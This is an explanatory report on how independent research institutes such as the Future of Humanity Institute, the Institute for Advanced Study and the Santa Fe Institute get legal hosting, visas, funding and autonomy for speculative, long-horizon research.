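# Independent Research Institutes as Homes for Speculative, Long-Horizon Science

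## What a research host provides and why some groups look outside universities

An independent research institute has its own legal identity, board and budget, and does not belong to a university, company or government department. The best-known example is the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, founded in 1930. Later ones include the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, the Perimeter Institute in Ontario and Canada's three national AI institutes. The newest kind, the focused research organization, is a temporary nonprofit team that builds one tool, dataset or method for public use. Founders of independent institutes often argue that some research is too speculative, too slow or too far from any one discipline to get a fair start in a university department.

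A host institution employs researchers, holds their money, takes legal responsibility for them and lends them its name. A group that leaves a university has to find another way to get this support. Researchers can also lose it when a university closes their centre, as the University of Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits FHI with the concept of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In its closing statement, FHI reported that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In its own statement, which a commenter copied into the online thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Oxford thanked the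 researchers and gave no reason.

### What an institute must buy, build or borrow

A research host has to sign employment contracts, run payroll, withhold tax, insure the premises and answer any lawsuits. A university does this through central offices and recovers part of the cost as overhead on grants. An independent institute can buy nearly all of these services from accountants, insurers and payroll firms, but not the legal entity that signs the contracts. Its founders must either create one, by incorporating, appointing a board and obtaining charitable status, or operate under an existing organization's.

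Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes fiscal sponsorship, the usual American way to borrow a nonprofit's legal status. A project operates under an existing tax-exempt nonprofit, which receives the project's donations and grants and may also keep its books and file its taxes. In the fuller version, which practitioners call Model A, the sponsor also hires the project's staff, sponsors their visas and has ultimate control over the project's assets and liabilities, according to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide for founders in the effective altruism movement. Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that also does its own research, offers this service to outside teams, according to its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Ashgro, a sponsor for AI safety projects, typically charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's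 revenue, so a team that raises $1 million a year would pay $50,000 to $100,000. It is meant for groups that are temporary or too small to run a charity, such as a new five-person organization working on AI policy. A team that leaves a university for a sponsor has not become an independent institute, since it still depends on a host, though probably one with fewer committees.

The choice of host also affects how easily a group can get visas for foreign researchers. The H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, has an annual cap, and employers subject to it have to enter a lottery. Congress exempted people who work at universities, at nonprofits affiliated with universities, and at nonprofit or governmental research organizations, as USCIS, the US immigration agency, explained in a 2006 memorandum. An independent institute can therefore qualify either as a research organization in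 its own right or through a university. According to Duane Morris' *Navigating H-1B Cap*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 rules, a nonprofit that qualifies through a university must have an active working relationship with it for research or education, and a "fundamental activity" that contributes directly to the university's mission. The older test required the nonprofit to be "primarily engaged" in research or education, which was harder to meet for an organization that also did other work.

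The exemption may soon save institutes a good deal of money. In August, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition that falls under the cap, a fee that exempt institutes would not have to pay. They might still have to pay a separate $100,000 entry fee, the first version of which, in 2025, also covered universities. *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the administration renewed the entry fee in September after a court had blocked it.

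A new institute has to build up its eligibility for grants over time. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national funding agency, lets universities, recognised independent research organisations, NHS bodies and a few other types of organisation apply for any call whose criteria they meet. Under UKRI's *Organisational eligibility* rules, charities and social enterprises may apply only to particular calls. To become eligible more widely, an institute must be nonprofit, UK-based and UK-owned, and must show a research record, formal financial controls and financial viability, for example through three years of audited accounts. In August 2026, sixteen organisations, including the Royal Academy of Engineering, objected in an open letter to the three years of accounts and to a threshold of about £500,000 a year in research income or spending, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI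 urged to loosen funding rules for new research bodies* (2026). They called the result a "de facto ban on supporting new organisations" and wanted UKRI to accept substantial backing from a funder it already trusts as evidence instead. UKRI replied that it has to assure value for public money and was considering what more it could do.

A public funder has reason to ask whether a grantee will still exist when the grant ends. But a new institute can't provide three years of accounts, so for its first three years it needs either other funding or a university partner to submit the application.

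Only degree-granting bodies can enrol doctoral students, so an institute that cannot award degrees needs a formal affiliation with a university, such as an adjunct title or joint degree, to have them. Otherwise, it can train young researchers without offering a degree. Affiliation usually also brings library access, though free preprints have made this less important in physics and computer science. Institutes can buy computing, but it can take up most of the budget of a group that trains large AI models.

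A research host can lend a group its reputation, which the group cannot buy. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history of FHI, recalls that many of the institute's topics once drew "sneers of derision". It also reprints a 2018 poem by Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, which gives a reason to base such an institute at Oxford: odd interests are "shielded from ridicule" among the gowns and mortar boards. An established reputation helps most with the strangest work and in that work's first years, when a new institute has no reputation of its own to lend.

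### Why speculative, slow work fits badly

Speculative research starts from a question that may have no answer, or none that existing methods can find. The value of long-horizon research may not be known for a decade or more. Projects that are both speculative and long-horizon are the difficult cases. A study that follows newborns into middle age is long-horizon but hardly speculative, since its methods are standard and it mainly needs patience and money.

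Quantum gravity is an example of speculative, long-horizon science. Physicists have tried since the 1930s to reconcile general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, with quantum mechanics. They have several candidate theories, but the effects that would most clearly distinguish them become strong only at energies about a million billion times those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator. A physicist can spend a whole career on one candidate without seeing an experiment that settles whether it is right.

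The risk from AI is the obvious case in existential-risk research. Sandberg recounts that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and that its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and for some years afterwards its staff met AI practitioners who doubted there was any science in the subject. The systems that worried Bostrom did not exist, so researchers could test little. A reviewer in 2009 could not have known that AI companies and government agencies would be working on the same questions by 2024.

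In an annual review of either project, a reviewer who cannot tell whether the central idea is right will count papers, citations and grants won, so researchers sensibly pursue these. Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI, with three salaried researchers besides its director, produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and five books. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have served to fulfil grants, and that members felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise.

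Three-year grants have a similar effect at an earlier stage, because applicants have to describe their results before starting. A grant for Bostrom's 2009 book would have promised one chapter on AI among several, and turning that chapter into a five-year project would have counted as a failure to deliver. FHI's first major project, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, ran from 2006 to 2008. The staff produced the required "deliverables" and tried to use them as cover for work on their other questions. A junior researcher on a three-year contract also needs publishable results by about the end of the second year, in time to apply for the next job, so a question that might take ten years is a risky choice.

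The third difficulty is that universities hire by discipline. Posts belong to departments, which judge candidates by their own standards. FHI's appointment panels included outside members of the faculty, who had to understand a candidate's work. FHI wanted computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, but Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to make senior appointments of people whose home discipline was not philosophy.

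This evidence comes from one author's history of one institute, and the author warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. It shows how the pressures worked at FHI, but we would need comparative studies to know whether longer funding changes what researchers do in general.

### What universities give in return

Universities have hosted a great deal of slow and unconventional research. Oxford housed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) for 19 years and helped it get started. FHI's first funding came from the donor James Martin, through an interdisciplinary school he had funded at the university, and the institute shared offices with an Oxford centre for practical ethics.

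Students may be the largest benefit of a university host. They arrive every year, they have not yet committed to a view, and most of their funding comes from elsewhere. When FHI started a doctoral scholarship programme in 2018, it drew students who were already at Oxford in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. An independent institute would have had to recruit each of them from outside.

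Tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only for grave cause, suits long-horizon work about as well as any arrangement yet devised. But it is hard to get, and a young academic must first spend years being judged by a discipline. Because the university could hardly dismiss anyone, FHI gave contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 percent of the people it hired. Sandberg defends this practice, saying it let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. It is not clear that FHI was wrong to rely mostly on short-term jobs, even though it was built to study long-term questions.

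A university also draws on tuition, public grants, gifts and investments, so it can lose one funder without closing, which few independent institutes can do. FHI got 60 percent of its money between 2005 and 2016 from the Oxford Martin School and the rest from private donors and Amlin, a reinsurance company.

A host also provides scrutiny by peers, which researchers need even though they resent it. This matters more where experiments are scarce, because peer criticism may be the only check on a wrong idea in quantum gravity or existential risk. FHI's members responded to AI practitioners' doubts by publishing at AI conferences, where reviewers with no stake in the institute could reject their papers. An independent institute has to seek out critics if its staff, board and donors already agree with one another.

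Independence would not have solved some of FHI's problems. Sandberg admits that the institute neglected university politics, misjudged how its messages would sound to colleagues, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too large for one, with about 40 staff at its peak. An independent institute can make similar mistakes with its landlords, regulators and donors.

### Autonomy has four parts

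Autonomy here means control over the research agenda, hiring, spending and publication. An institute may have some of these without the others, as FHI did in its later years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, largely free of conditions, so FHI could choose what to work on. But Sandberg reports that a large part of the second grant stayed unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring altogether. Spending was also slow. One small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Researchers published freely, although from 2022 the institute could no longer update its own website.

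Other hosts divide control differently. A company laboratory may recruit in a week and pay well, but the company decides what its scientists can publish. A team under a fiscal sponsor usually picks its own topics and people, but the sponsor makes the final decisions about money. A legally independent institute formally has all four powers, but if it has a single donor, its leaders will still think hard about the agenda in the year the donor decides whether to renew.

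### The main kinds of money

How an institute gets its money therefore does much to decide how free it is.

| Kind of money | What it is | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Invested capital whose returns pay for an institution indefinitely | No renewal to win, but the capital must be many times the yearly budget |
| Block grant | Money that an institution may spend as it judges best | Freedom until the funder reconsiders |
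| Project grant | Money for one described piece of work, usually for a few years | A plan that predates the findings |
| Milestone funding | Money that a funder releases as a team meets agreed technical goals | Works only if both sides can name the goals in advance |
| Matching funding | Public money promised in proportion to private gifts, or the reverse | Each gift goes further, but losing one source can mean losing both |
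| Spend-down fund | Capital that its trustees mean to use up by a set date | Cheaper than an endowment, with a known end |

Milestone funding suits a team that is building an instrument, but it would be nearly useless for quantum gravity, where nobody can specify the intermediate goals. Project grants can divert an institute from its main research. Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study systemic risk in insurance, and the work proved useful to the industry but was, in Sandberg's judgement, "not a natural fit". Sandberg concludes from FHI's 19 years that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum.

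An endowment is the purest form of such money, and simple arithmetic shows why it is rare:

capital needed = yearly budget ÷ payout rate

The payout rate is the share of its endowment that an institution spends each year. To cover a $20 million budget at a payout rate of 4.5 percent, an institute needs an endowment of about $444 million ($20 million ÷ 0.045). The rate cannot go much higher if the fund is to last. If investments earn 7 percent a year and inflation is 2.5 percent, trustees can spend about 4.5 percent a year and keep the fund's purchasing power. Spending 6 percent would reduce that purchasing power by roughly 1.5 percent a year.

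American colleges stay near this range. NACUBO, the association of college business officers, calculates the rate by dividing each year's spending by the endowment's market value at the start of the year. Its *2024 NCSE Public Tables Spending Rates* gives averages between 4.0 and 4.8 percent for 2015 to 2024, and NACUBO reported 4.9 percent for fiscal 2025. To support a $20 million budget, a founder would need an endowment of $500 million at 4.0 percent or about $408 million at 4.9 percent.

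A spend-down fund is cheaper than a permanent endowment because it spends its capital as well as its returns. If investments earn 4.5 percent above inflation, about $260 million will pay for the $20 million-a-year institute for 20 years, compared with $444 million to pay for it indefinitely. FHI's £13.3 million grant was at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, but as an endowment it would have yielded only about £600,000 a year, far too little for a staff of 40. Spread over five years, it came to nearly £2.7 million a year.

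## The Institute for Advanced Study: permanent posts paid from an endowment

The Institute for Advanced Study, in Princeton, New Jersey, has paid for permanent research posts out of an endowment since 1933. The money came from Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, who sold their Newark department store in 1929 and wanted to put the proceeds to public use. According to Lila Corwin Berman's encyclopedia entry *Institute for Advanced Study*, they first imagined a new university. Abraham Flexner, an education reformer whose 1910 report had led many weak American medical schools to close, persuaded them to fund something smaller. They gave $5 million, incorporated the institute on 20 May 1930 and made Flexner its first director. By 1939 it had another $3 million, according to TIME's *Aydelotte for Flexner*.

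Unlike most universities, the institute awards no degrees, charges no tuition and requires no teaching. It has a small permanent faculty and, each year, a much larger group of visiting researchers, called members, who stay for one term to several years. Flexner's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939) describes each school within the institute as running its own affairs, without faculty meetings or committees. When a Harvard professor who had won a stipend wrote to ask what his duties were, Flexner replied that he had none, "only opportunities".

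Money limited the institute's choice of subjects. The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute* (1957) put the endowment at about $18 million, too little to cover many fields well, so the institute picked fields that a few people could cover without laboratories. Mathematics suited it best. History came next, partly because foundations and governments spent so little on it. Economics and politics were a poor fit because the institute had few facilities for statistics and was removed from current affairs. In 1949 it merged its School of Economics and Politics into a new School of Historical Studies. It added a School of Natural Sciences in 1966 and a School of Social Science in 1973.

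### What it borrowed from Princeton

The institute had no building for its first six years. Flexner recalls that Princeton University's mathematicians hosted the institute's mathematicians in Fine Hall, some humanists were guests in McCormick Hall, and the economists had a suite at the Princeton Inn. His own office was on Nassau Street, among dentists and chiropractors. He had favoured the town because the university had a small, strong graduate school, and he wrote that the institute's debt to the university could never be "fully appreciated".

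The institute began inside one of the best mathematics departments in the country, and the colleagues there mattered more than the rooms. It hired three of its first five professors, Oswald Veblen, James Alexander and John von Neumann, from the university. Veblen gave up his chair there in 1932 to become the institute's first professor, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An early history of computing at Princeton*. In 1945 the institute helped pay for the university's Firestone Library, and the institute's scholars still have the same library privileges as Princeton's faculty.

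The institute has no administrative connection to its neighbour but still benefits from it. *Space for Discovery* (2026), the institute's report to its donors, describes how Gianmarco Caldini, a visiting graduate student, was puzzling over a footnote in a decades-old paper that promised a proof nobody could find. His landlady happened to introduce him to her neighbour William Browder, one of the paper's two authors. Caldini and Browder then produced a new proof with Camillo De Lellis, a professor at the institute. Donor reports favour such stories, but this meeting would have been very unlikely at an institute in open country.

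Flexner wrote that the institute was indebted to Hitler for Albert Einstein, von Neumann and Hermann Weyl, who had held the most prestigious mathematics chair in Germany. In 1933 a new institute with money could hire people who would probably have stayed where they were in ordinary times. Its early success is therefore weaker evidence for the endowment model than it seems.

### Who pays and who decides now

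The Institute for Advanced Study's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* give these figures for the year to June 2025:

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Endowment at year end | 1,262.7 |
| Operating expenses | 92.7 |
| Endowment money spent on operations | 61.9 |
| Private gifts and grants | 60.9 |
| Government grants | 5.3 |

The endowment thus paid for about two-thirds of the year's operations. Its share was lower in the 2020–21 budget, for which the institute's *Spotlight 2020–21* reported 53 percent from the endowment, 31 percent from private donors and 10 percent from government agencies. Government grants covered about 6 percent of expenses in 2025. The total share from grants was somewhat higher, because that figure excludes private grants, which the accounts combine with gifts.

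The trustees set the payout rate each year. They budgeted 4.84 percent for 2025, but the institute spent 5.12 percent, close to the rate at American colleges. At the budgeted rate, the institute would need an endowment of about $1.9 billion to cover all its spending.

The institute still has to raise money despite its $1.26 billion endowment. The endowment's investments earned $88.0 million in 2025, a return of 7.4 percent. Without the $46.0 million that donors added, the endowment would have grown by only 2.2 percent after the year's spending, slightly less than American inflation. Four donors supplied 31 percent of contributions in 2025 and 44 percent in 2024. Some of the large donors are also trustees, including John Overdeck, the board's chair, who recently endowed a professorship in the theory of computing. Donors have placed restrictions on nearly two-thirds of the endowment. Much of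 it is also hard to turn into cash quickly, since about 85 percent of the institute's investments are in hedge funds and private partnerships. The institute has $80 million in bank credit lines, which it did not use in 2024 or 2025.

This money supports few people. In 2020–21 the institute had 25 permanent professors, who chose about 250 members from more than 1,500 applicants. Its 2025 accounts list some 200 fellowships a year. The schools of mathematics and natural sciences each cost a little under $15 million, historical studies $10.9 million and social science $5.7 million. The institute also runs a housing complex and a dining hall for its scholars, and offers mortgages to full-time professors.

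Professors decide what they work on and which members to invite, but the trustees can appoint a new professor against the faculty's vote. In 1973 the director, Carl Kaysen, nominated the sociologist Robert Bellah for a permanent post. *Institute for Advanced Study*, a letter to the editors of the Harvard Crimson, gives the faculty vote as 13 against, 8 in favour and 3 abstaining. In answer to a suggestion that the mathematicians were trying to take over, it points out that five of the 13 were historians. The trustees approved the appointment anyway, but Bellah eventually declined it.

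### Flexner's case for useless knowledge

Flexner's essay defended this kind of institution. He argued, roughly, that the most useful inventions depend on earlier theory, produced by people who were curious and did not care about its use. He thought no administrator could tell in advance which theory would matter, so institutions should find able people, leave them alone, and put up with "some harmless cranks".

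Flexner's best example is radio. James Clerk Maxwell worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz detected them in 1887 and 1888. Guglielmo Marconi, who became famous for wireless, added in Flexner's view "merely the last technical detail". Flexner also cites non-Euclidean geometry, which Carl Friedrich Gauss was afraid to publish and which Einstein later needed for his theory of relativity. Another of his examples is Paul Ehrlich, who as a student neglected his anatomy course to play with coloured dyes and went on to develop the stains that hospitals used to examine blood.

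These cases do give a good reason not to judge all research by its expected applications. A funder who insisted on knowing the use beforehand would have turned down some of the most valuable work in the history of science, and a funder who checked on Maxwell's work after 20 years would still have found no practical application.

Flexner's examples don't show how often curiosity-driven research proves useful, because he started from famous successes and worked backwards. He could have made a fair case for military research or for rich amateurs in the same way. To test his claim, we would need to count the theories that led nowhere and know what the same money would have bought in directed research. He admits that the waste "looks prodigious" and replies that the benefits of bacteriology far outweighed the waste in developing it, but he chose that example knowing how bacteriology had turned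 out. To his credit, he also mentions cases that point the other way. Louis Pasteur drew general theory from problems with beer and diseased vines, and Ehrlich found his treatment for syphilis by deliberately searching for one.

A more serious gap for anyone founding an institute is that none of the scientists the essay celebrates worked in a place like Flexner's. Michael Faraday ran a laboratory and lectured to the public, Gauss directed an observatory, and Hertz was a professor in Karlsruhe when he detected electromagnetic waves. Their careers are evidence for letting scientists choose their own questions, but not for relieving them of all other duties, which was the new part of Flexner's plan.

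Flexner's second argument does not depend on the historical record. He holds that knowledge, like music, needs no justification from its uses, and he declines to defend the institute by any practical results it might have. A private donor can accept that argument, but government agencies, which were paying for the institute's largest project after the war, usually want more justification.

### The Electronic Computer Project

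In late 1945 von Neumann gathered a small group of engineers at the institute to build an electronic computer. He argued, as the historian George Dyson recounts in *An Artificially Created Universe* (2012), that a purely scientific organization should do it because government laboratories were building machines for narrow purposes and a company would be too attached to its own past methods. He asked for about $100,000 a year for three years. The machine eventually cost a little under $1 million. According to the institute's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*, a guide to its archives, most of the money came from the US Army, the Office of Naval Research and the Atomic Energy Commission. The institute contributed staff, housing and some funds. RCA and IBM were also involved but did not contribute money.

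Many of von Neumann's colleagues disliked the idea. The pure mathematicians expected anyone who had done applied work during the war to leave it behind. The humanists noticed that the project would triple the School of Mathematics' budget, and worried about space. Elias Lowe, who studied ancient handwriting, cabled the director about mathematicians in the humanists' wing: "Over my dead body! And yours?" When the engineers asked for somewhere to plug in their tools, the only usable basement space they were offered was beside the men's lavatory, as Dyson recounts in *Off-the-Shelf Parts, Off-the-Wall Ideas*.

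Frank Aydelotte, who had succeeded Flexner as director, also supported a plan for a large nuclear laboratory and suggested building it in the institute's woods. In his recorded objection, Einstein warned the mathematicians against secret war work. The laboratory was never built there, but the Harvard Crimson's *Institute for Advanced Study Frees Scholar From Class, Tests, Students* (1953) reported that government agencies sponsored much of the mathematics and that this work was "necessarily secret". Marston Morse, one of the professors, told the Crimson that all grants now had to bear some relation to the Defense Department's objectives. He added that the mathematicians knew what the relation was but weren't sure the department did. The institute's founding plan had promised freedom from outside pressure, yet the institute had let a funder influence both its agenda and its publications.

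The machine began calculating in the summer of 1951 and was complete in January 1952. At least three computers came before it, but it was among the first to make full use of fast random-access memory, in which the machine can reach any stored item equally quickly. The memory held 1,024 "words" of 40 binary digits each, about five kilobytes, on 40 cathode-ray tubes. Each tube stored one digit of every word. To fetch a word, the machine read the same position on all 40 tubes at once, which took 24 microseconds. A word could be either a number or an instruction, so a program could change its own instructions while running.

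By March 1953 other organizations had finished eight copies of the machine, and by Dyson's figures the original and its copies held 37 of the 53 kilobytes of such memory in the world. In its early runs the original machine tested a conjecture by the 19th-century mathematician Ernst Kummer, which took 20 million multiplications and six hours. Nils Barricelli, a mathematical biologist, used it to simulate evolution among strings of numbers. The hydrogen bomb was a major reason for building the machine, and Dyson writes that the race for the bomb and the push for the computer sped each other up.

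Weather was the main civilian use. The same 1953 Crimson article raised the prospect of accurate forecasts "perhaps two years in advance", which are still far out of reach. But a group under Jule Charney developed the mathematics behind the first general circulation models, simulations of the whole atmosphere that climate science still relies on. Joseph Smagorinsky, a member of the group, later founded the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, now a federal laboratory at Princeton University.

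In the summer of 1957 the institute handed the computer over to Princeton University. The Harvard Crimson explained this as a matter of principle: designing the machine had been a problem worthy of von Neumann, but companies were by then improving on it, and looking after an old one was no longer "advanced study". That explanation is reasonable, but the dates suggest that the loss of von Neumann also mattered. He had left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955 and died in February 1957, and the project had no other defender of his standing. The machine ran until 1960, mostly for the university, and then went to the Smithsonian.

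The project shows that a theoretical institute can house experimental work, at least for a while. It had a famous professor whom the director would do almost anything to keep, and agencies willing to pay. It also benefited from the institute's great strength, the freedom for a mathematician to take up engineering in mid-career without asking a department. But it had no reason to stay, because the professors judged work by its novelty as theory and lost interest at about the point where a university or company would have started building the next machine. Several of the engineers left for places that wanted more computers. James Pomerene went to IBM, Willis Ware to the RAND Corporation, and Gerald Estrin to the University of California. Science probably lost little, since others had already copied the design, but a team whose instrument needed 20 years of upkeep would have fared worse.

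The computer is also awkward evidence for Flexner. Robbert Dijkgraaf, a later director, argues in an essay published with Flexner's that Flexner unintentionally made the digital revolution possible. Flexner did hire von Neumann, but von Neumann built the machine because it would be useful, and the agencies that funded it had definite uses in mind.

The institute's present work on AI mostly needs much less equipment. *Space for Discovery* describes a group of mathematicians and physicists who tested language models as science tutors. Further training on textbooks alone did not change the models' scores. The largest gains came from training on invented conversations in which a student made mistakes and a tutor corrected them. In the School of Social Science, Alondra Nelson's laboratory studies the minerals, energy and low-paid data work that AI depends on. In April 2025 Google DeepMind researchers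 came for a week-long workshop on AI in mathematics. The Nelson Center, which the institute opened in 2024 for collaborative projects, supports some work on AI, but the center accounted for less than 1 percent of the institute's spending in 2025.

### Prize counts and stalled scientists

The Institute for Advanced Study's *Mission & History* lists 36 Nobel laureates among its current and former professors and members. It also lists 46 of the first 64 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known mathematics prize, given to people under 40, and 23 of the first 27 winners of the Abel Prize, which usually honours a whole career.

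These numbers are remarkable, but they mostly reflect whom the institute invites. More than 8,000 people have been professors or members, some for only a term, and the institute considers scholars who already have established reputations. Niels Bohr and Einstein won their Nobel Prizes in the early 1920s, before the institute existed. The poet T. S. Eliot was visiting when he won the literature prize in 1948, for poems he had written elsewhere. The Fields count is the most impressive, because its winners are young and many visited before they won. Even so, a committee of leading mathematicians that picks the most promising applicants each year will pick many future medallists, whether or not the visit helps them. A fairer test would compare members with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

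Richard Feynman and Richard Hamming both thought that the institute harmed its scientists' work. Feynman, who had been a graduate student at Princeton University, wrote in his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985) that everyone has periods without ideas, and that teachers can get through them because they still have classes to teach and their students' questions lead back to interesting problems. The institute's professors, he wrote, had no students or experimenters to talk to, so they worried, which made things worse. The institute offered to share a professorship with the university so that Feynman could go on teaching, but he turned it down. Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, said in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that the institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created. He said they had been superb before they arrived and were only good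 afterwards. He blamed much of this on fame, which he thought makes people unwilling to work on the small problems that sometimes grow into large ones.

Hamming's comparison has the same weakness as the prize counts. If an institute hires people just after the best work of their lives, most of them will do less well afterwards, wherever they go. To show that the institute ruined them, Hamming would need to compare them with similar scientists who stayed at universities. Economists have since made such comparisons for tenure and for major prizes. There are counterexamples, though they are hand-picked successes, as Flexner's were. Von Neumann hardly stalled, and in 1956 C. N. Yang, then a professor at the institute, worked out with T. D. Lee of Columbia University that one of the basic symmetries of physics might fail. They won a Nobel Prize for this work the next year.

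Feynman's argument is harder to answer, because it explains how the harm would happen. Flexner had claimed that freedom brought "the danger of overwork" rather than stagnation, and reported that the wife of an English member had asked whether everyone worked until two in the morning. But he was the institute's director, and it was only six years old. A better reply is that most of the institute's scholars are visitors. One young mathematician told Flexner that in the ten years since his doctorate he had found it increasingly hard to keep up with his field. After a year in Princeton he had two papers in his head, and he expected to return in five or ten years, when he had fallen behind again. He taught and then had a year free, which is close to what Feynman wanted. The objection still applies to the 25 or so permanent professors, whose posts cost the most and last the longest.

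## The Santa Fe Institute: a small core, many visitors and no large founding endowment

The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, in New Mexico, had a plan much like Princeton's but almost none of its money. They wanted to study complex systems, such as economies, immune systems and cities, whose many different parts interact to produce patterns that are hard to predict from the parts alone. George Cowan, a chemist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, started weekly discussions with other senior scientists there in 1982. David Pines, a physicist from the University of Illinois, joined them the next year and brought in Murray Gell-Mann, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles.

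The group thought universities were poor places to start new fields. In *Conception to birth*, a history by John German, the institute's former communications director, early organizer Helene Slansky says that a physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to ask one department or the other for money. Government agencies would not fund a new institute without a track record.

The founders incorporated the institute in May 1984 and tested the idea on about 60 scientists at two workshops that autumn, with $50,000 from the MacArthur and Carnegie foundations. About 90 percent of the people they invited accepted, though the founders had expected most to decline.

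### The endowment that never came

In Web of Stories' *The structure at Santa Fe*, an interview recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann said he had long assumed that the institute would have permanent professors, as the Institute for Advanced Study did. He thought rich people would give an endowment of $100 million to $200 million for "a new exciting adventure". At a payout rate of 4.5 percent, the endowment would have provided $4.5 million to $9 million a year.

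Some early plans for the institute were larger. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) describes a $230 million proposal in its archives. The proposal set aside $80 million for forty chairs, $60 million for a hundred scientists and $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms. The founders also meant to grant doctorates, and Gell-Mann wrote that experiments would distinguish their institute from the one in Princeton.

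The institute's 1985 budget was $83,000. Most gifts were between $1,000 and $5,000, and many came from its own board. Larger sums arrived in late 1986 and early 1987. Cowan knew the head of research at the US Department of Energy, who arranged $250,000 a year for four years. The National Science Foundation (NSF) matched that amount after a dinner at which Jack Campbell, a former governor of New Mexico, asked the NSF's director how experts reviewing proposals from their own fields could ever support anything new.

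This paid for workshops but not for forty chairs. According to Pines, the founders formally gave up the original plan only after 1991. By then the institute was renting space, and in 1994 it moved to a house in the hills that Cowan helped pay for. Neighbours worried about traffic and expansion, and the city allowed the move on condition that the institute build no laboratories or student dormitories. Li Vigni argues that the shortage of money, the choice of site and the founders' background in physics explain why complexity research relies so heavily on computer models. The bylaws provided for laboratories, so money mattered. But several founders had used computer simulation in nuclear research, so even a richer institute with a few laboratories might have done much the same science.

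Gell-Mann came to think the smaller staff was mostly an improvement, because a large permanent staff would have made it harder to change direction. But he called a recent decision to end all long-term senior appointments "silly". He said that research contracts and ideas needed some continuity, and that few professors would leave a senior university post without reasonable assurance of a long stay. He also thought that work combining many fields favoured somewhat older people.

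### Who does the work and who pays them

With no large founding endowment, the institute let other employers pay most of its scientists. Fundit's *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which reproduces the institute's call for fellows starting in 2027, lists 10 resident faculty, 21 postdoctoral researchers, more than 100 external faculty and about 1,000 visitors a year.

Resident professors have limited terms and no tenure, but some stay a long time. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Santa Fe Institute* show that physicists Geoffrey West and Sidney Redner were on the payroll every year from 2015 to 2024, so Gell-Mann seems to have got much of what he wanted. The five professors named in the 2024 filing earned between about $188,000 and $292,000. At those rates, ten professors cost roughly $2 million a year before benefits. The resident professors provide continuity and give the postdoctoral fellows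 someone to learn from.

The Santa Fe Institute (2025) selects up to four fellows a year for its main fellowship, which is partly funded by Pam Omidyar and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The fellows stay for up to three years, choose their own research and do no teaching. Most go on to become university professors. The institute sponsors J-1 exchange visas for them but not H-1B visas, which limits its hiring from abroad.

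External faculty work mainly elsewhere, mostly at universities, and typically spend a few weeks a year in Santa Fe. They give the institute ties to more than 70 institutions, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *SFI welcomes new 2025 external professors* (2025). Hiring a hundred of them full-time at the resident professors' rates would cost more than $20 million a year, while the institute's total spending in 2024 was $17.0 million. In effect, universities pay for the job security that the institute does not offer. The drawback is that these scientists' students, grants and deadlines are elsewhere. In its first years the institute tried to organize formal research networks on immunology, proteins, cognition and artificial intelligence, but Pines admits that none of them formed.

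Visitors come for a few days or weeks, many to attend one of the 30 or more workshops and other meetings the institute holds each year. The institute pays some of them fees, but a meeting that leads nowhere costs it far less than a bad appointment. It also runs a four-week summer school for about 50 people. More than a thousand students attended between 1988 and 2010, including some who later worked at similar institutes in other countries.

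Companies, governments and nonprofits can pay to join a network of more than 25 members, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Applied Complexity*. Members help organize meetings on practical problems, can commission a workshop for their own executives and get five free places at the summer school. The institute's yearlong course, *ACtioN Academy*, includes two meetings in person and six online. In 2024 the institute's total programme fees were $1.2 million, equal to about 7 percent of its spending, though it may count some members' payments as contributions.

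The institute spends little on equipment and more on administration. Li Vigni puts annual spending on technology in 2019 and 2020 at $220,000 to $250,000, about 2 percent of the budget. The institute's negotiated overhead rate on federal grants was 57 percent in 2023, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 320101*, so $100,000 of eligible research costs could bring up to $57,000 more to run the institute. A small institute has fewer grants over which to spread administrative costs.

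### Citicorp and the economics programme

The institute's first formal research programme grew out of Citicorp's heavy losses in Latin America. John Reed, one of the bank's leaders, wanted to know why its economists had not foreseen them. In 1986 he met Robert McCormick Adams, a member of the institute's board, who suggested that its scientists might help. After a day of discussion in Santa Fe that August, Reed agreed to pay for a workshop.

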